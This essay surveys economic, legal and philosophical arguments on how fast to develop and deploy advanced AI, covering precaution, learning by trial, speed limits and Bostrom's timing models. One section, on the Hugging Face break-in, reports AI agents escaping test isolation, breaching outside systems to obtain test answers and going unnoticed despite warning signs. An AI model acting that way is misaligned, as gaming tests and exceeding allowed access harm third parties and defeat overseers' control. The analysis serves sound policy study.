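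In law and politics, the case for caution under uncertainty usually appears as the precautionary principle. The best-known version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This version is fairly weak, because it rules out one excuse for inaction and still requires governments to consider costs.

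Stronger versions of the precautionary principle require regulators to ban or restrict an activity whenever it might do significant harm. Stewart, in *Environmental Regulatory Decision making under Uncertainty*, calls that rule conceptually unsound because uncertainty alone does not justify a restriction. He thinks regulators should still consider people's aversion to large harms and what they could learn before letting a risky activity proceed. His approach keeps the reasoning behind quasi-option value without presuming that every uncertain activity should stop.

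The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the most influential objection to the strong principle, notably in his book *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that precaution against one risk often creates another. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal, and one that bans a pesticide may suffer more malaria. If regulators must prevent every possible harm, they can neither permit the pesticide nor ban it. In Sunstein's view, the principle appears to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. The physicist David Deutsch objects that precaution also holds back the knowledge people would need to survive unforeseen dangers.

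In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein defended narrower precautionary principles for those two kinds of harm. He argued, much as Arrow and Fisher had, that it makes sense to pay something to keep the option of preventing an irreversible harm. For the worst catastrophes, when nobody can assign probabilities to them, he argued that it may make sense to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. In both cases, he wanted regulators to consider the precaution's own costs and any new risks it would create.

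These narrower principles would apply to an uncontrolled superintelligence, but also to a world government that nobody could remove. If the two are about equally bad, choosing the policy with the least bad worst outcome gives no answer. The decision then depends on how likely each one is, even if the estimates are poor.

In *Precautionary principle* (2008), Gollier and Treich warn that interested parties may exploit a lack of evidence, and that governments may use the principle for demagogy or to protect domestic industries. Le Pogam has a similar worry about rules that favour large firms. A real danger might still justify some rules, but regulators would need advice from people with no stake in the result.

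### A duty to regulate under international law

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, although no treaty contains this duty. They first claim that the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law and applies beyond environmental problems. They then combine it with the right to life in human rights law, which they interpret as requiring states to protect people from threats as well as not to kill them. They conclude that because the possible harm is extinction, scientific uncertainty does not excuse a state's failure to regulate.

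Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that scientists disagree about how likely extinction is, and that most experts who warn of it do not claim it is probable. They also acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the exact content of the precautionary principle. They point out that existing rules, including the European Union's AI Act, do not directly address extinction. If their argument is right, the basic legal framework for regulating AI already exists, so governments would not have to create a duty from scratch.

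One answer is that the precautionary principle does not yet have the legal force they give it. In 1998 the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization declined to decide whether it had become a general principle of international law. In 2010 the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof in a dispute over pulp mills on the River Uruguay. But in 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea noted a trend towards making the approach part of customary law. The principle's status is therefore unsettled, and applying it to a danger outside environmental law would be a further step.

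The strongest answer is that a government has the duty but could try to meet it in several ways, such as testing models before release, licensing developers, making firms liable for harm, or joining a worldwide halt. The right to life does not clearly favour the halt, because a government that blocks AI may also block medical advances that would save lives. Sunstein's objection therefore applies to the legal argument too. Druzin and colleagues' argument is most persuasive against governments that do nothing. It gives much less support to any particular form of central control, since each state could regulate the developers in its own territory without handing power to a common authority.

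## Whether the dangers are learned by waiting or by trying

In the worked example, waiting was better than deploying because society would know after one period whether the technology was harmless. But waiting does not always reveal a technology's dangers. Learning by waiting means finding out about them over time without deploying the technology further, as when researchers study it while few people use it. Learning by doing means finding out by building and using more of it, which is necessary when a danger appears only once many people use it.

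### When time alone brings knowledge

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one. The new technology improves faster but may turn out to have many harmful uses, an outcome the paper calls a disaster. In a disaster, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of them cannot switch back.

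Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it has a constant chance of arriving each year, so every quiet year is some evidence that none will come. In the numerical example, the probability that a disaster is coming starts at 20 per cent, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. Twenty quiet years would lower the probability to about 8 per cent, and forty to about 3 per cent.

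A sector should switch to the new technology once the extra output it would gain this year exceeds its expected loss. That loss is the chance of a disaster this year, multiplied by the chance that the sector cannot switch back, multiplied by everything it would then lose by being stuck. As a disaster becomes less likely and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows, more sectors should switch, starting with those where the damage would be smallest. Adoption should therefore be gradual, and usually slow at first.

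Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly if the damage would exceed what the technology produces. A more capable technology does more damage, and a sector that cannot stop using it suffers growing losses far into the future. At their discount rate of 4 per cent a year, a permanent yearly loss that grows by 2.6 per cent a year is worth about 71 times its first year's amount, and one that grows by 3.8 per cent is worth 500 times. Most of a fast-improving technology's benefits also lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up only a small part of them.

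In their example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 per cent. But by their formula, the first sectors should adopt the faster technology after about 9 years and the slower one after about 18. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner. The case for slowing down because AI is improving quickly therefore depends on the harm being large.

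The weak point in Acemoglu and Lensman's argument is its assumption about how society learns. They assume that a disaster arrives at the same rate however few sectors use the technology, so people would discover the danger even if nobody used it. They defend this simplification by saying that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. But they acknowledge that early use might increase the risk or speed up learning, and leave both possibilities to future work.

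They also assume that the technology keeps improving at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it. Their result is therefore about how fast AI should spread through the economy. It does not directly support a halt on building more capable AI, which would stop the improvement itself. The remedies they consider are taxes on use and temporary bans in the most dangerous sectors, either of which an ordinary national government could impose.

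### When harms appear only in use

In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) reaches a different conclusion by changing the assumption about how people learn of harms. He considers two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first equals the scale of its use, so it is 10 per cent at a tenth of full scale and zero with no use. He contrasts this with "lab learning", his name for Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that people can discover harms without adopting the technology.

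Suppose that full use of a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, that it also does damage of 5 in each period if the technology is harmful, and that people value the second period's results at 90 per cent of the first's. If they expect to learn nothing, they should adopt the technology only if the chance of harm is below 20 per cent. If they learn from use and can withdraw the technology, full adoption is worthwhile up to a chance of harm of about 32 per cent, because they risk only one bad period but gain the benefits of both if the technology proves harmless.

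If people cannot withdraw the technology, wider use makes them more likely to discover the harm but leaves them with more of it. With the same figures, if there were nothing to learn, someone who put the chance of harm at 15 per cent would adopt the technology fully and someone who put it at 21 per cent would reject it. Because use can reveal the harm, the first should instead start at about three quarters of full scale and the second at slightly under half.

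The table shows how the chance to learn changes the best rate of adoption in the first period. An optimist here is someone who would adopt AI on present evidence, and a pessimist is someone who would not.

| How people learn | If they can withdraw AI | If they cannot withdraw AI |
|---|---|---|
| Only by using it | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, some pessimists faster |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists do not change |

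Learning by doing does not always favour speed. It does so most clearly when people can undo their choices, but the argument for central control starts from irreversible ones.

Gans has good reasons for thinking that some harms appear only in use, since the effects of AI often depend on how people respond to it. AI that writes essays might discourage students at first but give them better personal teaching over time. A new social media algorithm might seem harmless in a short test and change people's behaviour only after wide release. He also points out that discovering a harm is of limited use without a safer design ready to replace the harmful one, so he wants public funding for several approaches to AI. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), an article for general readers, he recommended small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage, instead of a pause.

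But his model always has a second period in which society can act on what it has learned. This assumption suits the harms he mainly discusses, such as job losses, misinformation and weaker computer security. He notes that fears of catastrophe mostly concern artificial general intelligence, not the systems in use when he wrote. The assumption would fail if the first use of a system killed everyone, because nobody would be left to act on the knowledge gained.

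### A small trial

A trial might teach people what they need to know at a fraction of the risk. In the earlier example, a technology had a 10 per cent chance of causing a permanent loss of 100 and otherwise yielded 10 in each of two periods. Waiting to learn whether it would cause the loss was worth 9. Suppose society can instead learn this by using the technology at one tenth of full scale in the first period.

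If the technology is harmless, the trial yields 1 and full deployment then yields 10, so the expected benefit is 0.9 × 11 = 9.9. If the harm is proportional to the trial's size, the expected loss is 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the trial is worth 9.9 − 1 = 8.9. That is almost as good as learning by waiting, and far better than waiting without learning anything. But if even a small trial can cause the whole loss, the expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10, and the trial is worth 9.9 − 10 = −0.1. Never using the technology would then be slightly better.

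For cases between these, let *f* be the chance that a trial of a harmful technology causes the whole loss instead of a tenth of it. The trial is then worth 8.9 − 9*f*. Let *w* be the chance that waiting one period would reveal the truth, which makes waiting worth 9*w*. Waiting is better if *w* + *f* is more than about 0.99. Someone who thinks that research during a halt has a 60 per cent chance of revealing the truth should therefore prefer to wait if a trial of a harmful technology has more than about a 39 per cent chance of causing the whole loss.

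When the possible loss is larger, a trial has to be much safer. Suppose the whole loss is 100,000 and a trial that stays under control does no lasting harm. The trial is then better than a permanent ban only if a harmful technology has less than about a one in a thousand chance of getting out of control. People who fear extinction can therefore accept that experiments are informative and still oppose them.

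A trial must also be large enough to have a good chance of revealing the harm. If the chance of discovering the harm equals the scale of use, as in Gans's model, a trial at one tenth of full scale would miss it nine times out of ten. Full deployment after a trial that revealed no harm would then have an expected value of zero (0.9 × 10 − 0.09 × 100). Even if the trial's harm were proportional to its size, the total expected value for society would therefore be that of the trial alone, which is 0.9 − 1, or −0.1.

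In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a rule of this kind. A regulator first decides whether a new AI system can go straight to the public or needs a trial in a sandbox, a controlled setting with limited use. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. They argue that taxes alone would not achieve the best outcome, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what each of them expects.

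The dispute over step 3 therefore depends largely on whether the harm from advanced AI would be proportional to the size of a trial. It probably would be for biased hiring decisions or poor teaching, since a system used by a thousand people can mislead only those thousand. But a system that could design a deadly pathogen, or copy itself to computers outside its developer's control, might do its worst damage with a single user, because the damage would depend on what the system can do and reach. Developers could limit the damage by running the trial on a weaker system, but that might not reveal how a stronger one would behave.

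### A speed limit that follows the evidence

Regulators have to deal with both kinds of learning at once, and they usually know less than developers. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that chooses in each period how far to scale up a technology, if at all, and can never scale it back. The firm learns both from scaling up and from the passage of time, and these can interact, as when a side effect of heavy use takes years to appear. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks than society would be, because it keeps an unusually large share of the gains or escapes part of the harm.

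They propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm can scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level she would choose if she ran the technology herself with the information she has. Below the cap, the firm makes its own decisions and pays no penalty. The regulator can raise the cap after good news but holds it where it is after bad news.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that no other rule gives society a better worst-case guarantee. The worst case for each rule is whatever way of learning, and whatever appetite for risk within the model's limits, would make the firm's behaviour under that rule most harmful to society. If the firm knows no more than the regulator, she can do no better than choose the path herself, and the cap is based on that choice. If the firm knows more and stops below the cap, it has probably learned something worrying, and because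 it is more willing to take risks than society is, stopping is good for society too. If the firm wants to go further than the regulator would, the cap prevents it. The firm's private knowledge therefore cannot make the result worse on average than the regulator's own choice.

The second theorem is about whether the regulator would keep to the rule. A rule is time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, she can find no replacement that would do at least as well in every possible case and better in at least one. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that if the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that gives the best guarantee against uncertainty about both the firm's knowledge and its preferences. Other rules can match the guarantee by using the same cap and adding payments that reward the firm for scaling up to it. But the regulator would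 later want to remove those payments, so that a firm with bad news would stop sooner. She has no such reason to abandon the speed limit, so the firm does not need a binding promise that she will keep to it.

They add that both results still hold if people can also use the time to reduce the danger, for instance through safety research or new laws. This matters for step 3, because people may find a remedy during a delay even if they learn nothing new about how likely the danger is.

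The guarantee protects society against uncertainty about the firm, but not against the regulator's own errors. If she starts with a badly mistaken estimate of the danger, she will set the cap in the wrong place. The model also has only one firm, so no rival abroad can ignore the limit. It assumes the regulator wants only what is good for society, which critics of central control doubt. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide and how to enforce them. Their theorems support a type of rule but do not show that a world authority should administer it.

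They also comment on the 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. With hindsight, they think the call was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal.

Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), gives a reason to be careful with such evidence. It shows that when harms are rare and extreme, like a pandemic or a market crash, each period without a disaster makes a developer more optimistic. The developer may then be confident enough to continue when society, with the same belief, would prefer to stop. A tax on development may not prevent this, but a firm ceiling does. Years without a catastrophe are evidence of safety only if a dangerous technology would probably have caused one by then. They reveal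 little about dangers that only a more capable system could pose.

### Is it better to fail early?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI safety*, extend the preference for early failures into an argument against many AI safety measures. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher before she falls. Since a higher fall is worse, it would be wrong to give her the chalk. They argue that many safety measures are like the chalk, because they prevent small failures and so allow systems to become more powerful before the first serious one.

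The argument depends on four premises:

- A serious AI failure will happen. By a failure, they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome is likely to be.
- Safety measures make AI likely to be more powerful when it first fails.
- People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

Together these premises imply that people should not adopt the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and challenge anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false. They do not apply the argument to all precautions, since sterilising surgical instruments, for example, does not make the instruments more dangerous.

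The premise that failure is certain is the easiest to doubt. Suppose that without safety measures AI is sure to fail and do damage of 10, while with them any failure would do damage of 100. The measures are still worthwhile if they reduce the chance of failure to below 10 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues reply that this is too optimistic. Safety depends on fallible people and devices, and each step towards perfection is harder than the last, while causing damage takes no precision. Even if safety measures kept pace with the danger on average, they would sometimes fall behind, and the later this happened, the worse it would be. These are good reasons to doubt that safety measures will ever be perfect, but one that is far from perfect could still reduce the expected damage.

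A second reply is that people could limit the damage when AI fails. Cappelen and colleagues answer that repairing harm is usually harder than preventing it, and that limiting the damage may also delay failure until AI is more powerful. But they accept that some measures would both prevent failures and make them less harmful, just as handles fixed to a rock face can prevent a climber's fall or soften it. Such measures could be a good idea even if AI became more powerful.

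One reply is that people learn from failures how to avoid later ones. A climber who breaks an ankle may learn more than one who falls four feet, so a somewhat worse first failure might be worth having. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if helping the climber is wrong on the first climb, it is wrong on every later one. They add that organisations may apply the lessons too slowly to keep up with AI. But they admit they have no decisive answer to someone who thinks a severe first failure, unlike a mild one, would end all climbing for ever.

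The argument also does not count against halting AI development. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader, who had only skimmed it, objected that the story of the climber does not fit the main safety measure people propose, which is to pause or halt AI. A halt would keep the climber at four feet. Cappelen and colleagues themselves list bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware among the policies that might follow from their argument. The argument counts mainly against measures that make AI look safe enough to keep scaling up. People who want to learn by trying can still take from it that mistakes do less harm while systems are weak, provided that developers learn from them.

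### The break-in at Hugging Face

About a month after Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that more powerful systems had not caused significant harm, OpenAI's models attacked another company. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills in July 2026. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The model mainly responsible was a highly capable research model that OpenAI had not released, running with reduced safeguards.

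The models were AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. They were trying to do well in the test and were looking for the answers in Hugging Face's data. In Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report on the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

Hugging Face limited some of the damage before OpenAI knew of its own role in the incident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials involved and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, brought in outside security advisers, and asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the models' behaviour. The two organisations published a 91-page analysis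 in late August alongside a 37-page report from OpenAI, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* sets out the company's plans to strengthen the security of its research systems, monitor its models' written reasoning, put more work into alignment during training, and centralise its incident response.

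OpenAI was not the only company to have such incidents. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, some of them as early as April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

On one reading of these events, trial and error worked. The failures exposed weaknesses in how developers isolate and monitor their models, and people could still correct those weaknesses. Outside researchers could study the failures, and other developers could learn from them. A halt before these models existed would have prevented the break-ins, but developers would have learned less about how such agents behave when they work together. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the behaviour. If so, part of the remedy was to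 use existing safeguards in research too, which would not require a halt or a new authority.

But OpenAI had already had a chance to learn from smaller failures. The behaviour behind the attack had emerged in its research systems more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's report on OpenAI's findings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on them. This supports Cappelen and colleagues' doubt that organisations would learn fast enough. METR and Redwood's independent analysis cannot settle how OpenAI handled the earlier signs, because OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

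The recovery also depended on the agents' goals and abilities. They were trying to get the answers to a test, and people could still find out what they had done and cut off their access. A more capable system might hide its actions better, or keep its access after people tried to remove it. The July attack does not show that any system could do this on a scale that threatens humanity, or that people could recover from the same mistake with a stronger system. In the terms of the small trial, a good recovery in July is evidence that *f* was low for those models, but much weaker evidence that it will be low for their successors.

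The attack also makes it harder to separate learning in the laboratory from learning by doing. Gans treats delay as the only downside of lab learning, yet these models harmed an outside company during an internal test. A law requiring testing before release would not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI was already testing the models. To make such tests safe, developers would need to isolate their systems reliably, and regulators would need some say over what happens before release. A rule that covers training and internal testing would regulate much more of a company's research than one that covers only its products.

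## What waiting costs

In the worked example, a society that waited lost one period of benefits from a technology that was probably harmless. With superintelligence, the greatest benefit might be much longer life, which would come too late for anyone who died during the delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) treats these deaths as the main loss from waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that superintelligence could cure their diseases and reverse ageing. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, not to Russian roulette, because people who decline will die anyway.

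He counts only the interests of people now alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting perspective. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. After a successful launch, everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. After a failed launch, everyone would die at once. If *x* is the chance of failure, launching now gives people more expected years than never launching if

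(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

The threshold is that high because the gain in lifespan is so large. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if the years after launch were also twice as good. But even someone who accepts the 97 per cent figure might do better by launching later, when the risk is lower.

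### How long to wait

Bostrom next assumes that safety research reduces the risk of a failed launch by a constant percentage each year. Meanwhile people keep dying at a rate *m*₀ of 2.5 per cent a year (1/40), which would fall to *m*₁, about 0.07 per cent, after a successful launch. If the risk starts at *x*₀ and falls at a continuous rate *g*, launching after *t* years gives an average person

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *x*₀e^(−*gt*))/*m*₁

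expected years of life. The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes when the risk has fallen to

*x*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *g*),

or immediately if the risk is already lower.

This explains why very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. If research halves the risk each year, people should wait until it is about 3 per cent, which takes less than four years even from a starting risk of 50 per cent. If research removes only 1 per cent of the risk each year, *x*\* is 69 per cent, so people who start at 50 per cent should not wait. A year of research would lower their risk by half a percentage point, while 2.5 per cent of people would die during that year. Long waits make sense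 only when safety progress is moderate or the starting risk is very high.

The table gives some of the optimal delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, first with all years of life counting equally and then with each year counting 3 per cent less than the one before.

| Risk removed each year | Starting risk 20%, no discount | Starting risk 50%, no discount | Starting risk 20%, 3% discount | Starting risk 50%, 3% discount |
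|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | Never launch |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 29.1 years |
| 10% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Discounting matters most when safety progress is slow, because when progress is fast the wait is too short for discounting to make much difference. At 3 per cent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching therefore falls from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent. Discounting can also favour an earlier launch if life afterwards would be much better, because impatient people want the improvement sooner.

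In a fuller version, Bostrom keeps the 3 per cent discount and assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good and that people value each additional year somewhat less than the last. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and research removes 10 per cent of it a year, the best delay is 8.4 years. The launch would still have about a 21 per cent chance of killing everyone. Even the best delay for people now alive can therefore end in a gamble that most of them would find appalling.

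The constant death rate also overstates the harm of a short delay. Among eight billion people, 2.5 per cent a year would be 200 million deaths, more than three times the actual number. Most people die old, so a real population would lose fewer people early in a delay and more later. If research removes 10 per cent of the risk each year and future years are not discounted, using today's death rate of about 0.8 per cent lowers the risk at which to launch from 19 per cent to about 6 per cent. With a starting risk of 20 per cent, the wait would then be several years instead of eight months.

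Waiting would also do less harm if ordinary medicine, or AI short of superintelligence, greatly slowed ageing. Bostrom acknowledges that this could justify much longer delays, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is.

### Fast progress, then a short pause

So far the launch time has been a free choice. Bostrom then separates the years before anyone can build AGI from any pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after someone builds AGI, because researchers could study the actual system and use its abilities in their work. Progress would then slow as they solved the easier problems.

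In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and research removes 5 per cent of the risk each year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for about four months, then 25 per cent for a year, 5 per cent for five years, and 2 per cent after that. The first 1.3 years of a pause would therefore remove almost half the remaining risk, and each later year would remove much less. The best pause lasts 3.6 months if the risk today is 5 per cent, 1.3 years if it is 50 per cent, and 5 years if it is 95 per cent.

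If people could also choose how soon AGI arrived, those who put today's risk at 50 per cent should, in this scenario, build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. They would launch five years earlier than if they had let AGI arrive on schedule and then paused for the same time, because they would skip the slow research that comes before AGI but still do the faster research during the pause. Bostrom's summary of his advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", means developing AGI quickly and then slowing down before launching it.

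He also lets developers test the system during the pause and launch sooner if it passes. In the same scenario, when nobody knows the initial risk, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and cuts the average risk at launch from 20 per cent to 17. In some other scenarios it shortens the pause. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on bad results.

If Bostrom is right about when safety research is most productive, a halt long before AGI would come while that research is still slow. But he assumes the speeds of research in his scenarios rather than measuring them. His model also treats all the risk from AI as coming at launch, although OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. If having AGI in a laboratory is already dangerous, hurrying to build it and then pausing looks much worse, and the safest time to pause may be earlier.

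### What the life-years leave out

Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk of everyone dying can also stand for the share of people who die at launch. One reader found a troubling implication: the simple model then gives the same value to a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and to the certain death of 97 per cent of people, with 1,400-year lives for the rest. Most people would regard the second policy as mass murder. Yet the first seems worse to anyone who cares even slightly about later generations, because it would probably leave nobody to have descendants.

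Bostrom replied that the threshold shows only when launching would raise life expectancy, not when it would be acceptable. He added that killing a random group of people may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the expected results are the same. The certain death of 97 per cent would also leave the survivors and the victims with extremely unequal lives, which some people think bad in itself. These are reasons to object more strongly to the killing than to the gamble, but they don't show that anyone should accept the gamble.

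Others criticised Bostrom for ignoring future generations. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader remarked that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked humanity's survival on slim hopes of immortality. Bostrom answered that he does not fully endorse the person-affecting perspective, but thinks it may be part of a sound moral view and so is worth studying separately. He also thinks actual governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to caring equally about everyone who might ever live.

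Even a small concern for future people makes the best delay much longer. Suppose the risk of extinction at launch starts at 50 per cent, research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, and nobody discounts the future. Bostrom's formula then gives a best delay of 9.4 years and a 19 per cent risk at launch. People willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely could wait almost 20 years and launch at a risk of about 6 per cent, which is two thirds lower.

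People also value things other than their own years of life. Another reader wanted their children to be happy, the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours delay but concern for elderly parents favours speed, so the two may roughly cancel out. He suggested that AI could help people understand the world better. He conceded that the wish for the world not to end needs a separate analysis, which he has not done. The model also omits outcomes that many people would consider worse than death, such as living under a tyranny that nobody could overthrow.

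The most forceful criticism is *Full speed ahead!*, in which the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that Bostrom replaces people's actual preferences with a narrow concern for their own well-being. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He also accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, by letting readers conclude that developers should hurry while being able to retreat, if challenged, to the modest claim that hurrying follows from certain assumptions. Bostrom does say that his analysis supports no particular policy by itself, though a reader could easily take "swift to harbor" as advice.

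Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Calculations of life expectancy can't settle this objection, which concerns who may impose the risk as well as its size. But a long halt would also be imposed on people who have not agreed to it. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a launch and, on average, less time to wait. If policy gave extra weight to the worst off, as he thinks many social planners would, the best delay would be shorter still.

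### Counting people who do not yet exist

By contrast, Bostrom's earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) takes an impersonal perspective, which counts everyone who might ever live. As Bostrom now summarises it, the paper shows that even very long delays in technology can be best if they lower existential risk. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose only 1 per cent of that time. The delay would therefore be worthwhile if it raised the chance of reaching such a future by a little more than 1 per cent.

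On this view, the deaths of people now alive matter, but the loss of all later generations matters far more. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* sets out this argument and then questions whether utilitarians, who judge actions by their effects on everyone's welfare, can rely on it. If AI systems replaced humanity and had good lives of their own, a utilitarian would need a further reason to count the result as a loss, though someone who cares about humanity itself would not. Possible reasons are that such systems might have no experiences at all, or that they might fill the future with things of no value.

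Concern for future people does not justify waiting forever, since other dangers could destroy civilisation in the meantime. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs these dangers against the risk of launching AGI. The goal is to maximise the chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of a successful launch is growing at a proportional rate higher than the background hazard, the rate at which other dangers could end humanity. The best time to launch is when the two rates are equal.

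If the background hazard is a constant *h* and research reduces the launch risk at a rate *g*, that point comes when the risk has fallen to *h*/(*h* + *g*). This is very similar to Bostrom's formula, but with humanity's risk of extinction in place of each person's risk of death. If the background hazard is 0.1 per cent a year and research removes 10 per cent of the launch risk annually, humanity should wait until the launch risk is just under 1 per cent. Starting from 50 per cent, this would take about 38 years, compared with the 9.4 years that Bostrom's formula gives for people now alive. From 20 per cent, it would take 29 years instead of eight months.

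The decision to launch or wait therefore depends heavily on the size of the background hazard. If the hazard were 1 per cent a year, the AI risk at which it is best to launch would rise to about 9 per cent, and the wait starting from a 50 per cent risk would fall to about 17 years. A government that feared its own destruction more than humanity's might use a higher figure for the hazard and accept a riskier launch than would be best for everyone. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* similarly argues that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce total existential risk if AI is dangerous compared with all other threats combined, and to increase it otherwise, because superintelligence could protect people from threats such as engineered diseases.

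Binder's rule also depends on continued safety research. If research stopped, the chance of a successful launch would stop improving, and any background hazard would favour launching at once, however risky the launch. Someone who rejects that conclusion could hope for later progress or try to reduce the background hazard. But if the halt never ended and humanity needed advanced AI to reach technological maturity, the result would be the permanent stagnation that Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe.

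### Dangers that come with time and with progress

Binder's background hazard is a state hazard, which builds up the longer people stay in a given condition, such as living with large nuclear arsenals. A step hazard comes with each advance in capability, as when developers first deploy a system that could escape their control. Bostrom drew this distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014).

Faster technological progress lowers the risk that builds up with each year of a dangerous period, but not the risk that comes with each new invention. Suppose civilisation must pass through a dangerous period with a 0.2 per cent chance of destruction each year. If the period lasts 50 years, the total risk is about 9.5 per cent. If technology develops twice as fast and the period lasts 25 years, the risk is about 4.9 per cent. But if the danger comes from ten inventions, each with a 1 per cent chance of ending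 civilisation, the total is about 9.6 per cent at either speed, as long as each invention is equally dangerous whenever it arrives.

Leopold Aschenbrenner uses this reasoning to defend faster growth in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), which he later revised with the economist Philip Trammell. He suggests that humanity is in a "time of perils", able to build weapons that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. As people grow richer, they value each additional purchase less and staying alive more, so they spend a larger share of their resources on safety. In Bostrom's summary, faster growth can therefore raise the risk in the near term but lower it overall by ending the dangerous period sooner.

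Stopping all technological progress would be a poor response to a state hazard, because people would remain in the dangerous condition until it destroyed them. Aschenbrenner and Trammell's argument is weaker against slowing AI alone. If AI brings mostly step hazards and safety research takes years however rich people are, faster AI development would make each step more dangerous by leaving less time to prepare for it. Slowing AI while medicine, energy and defences against disease continued to improve might then reduce both kinds of danger. This would not be possible if those fields needed the same advanced AI to progress.

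### How much risk is growth worth?

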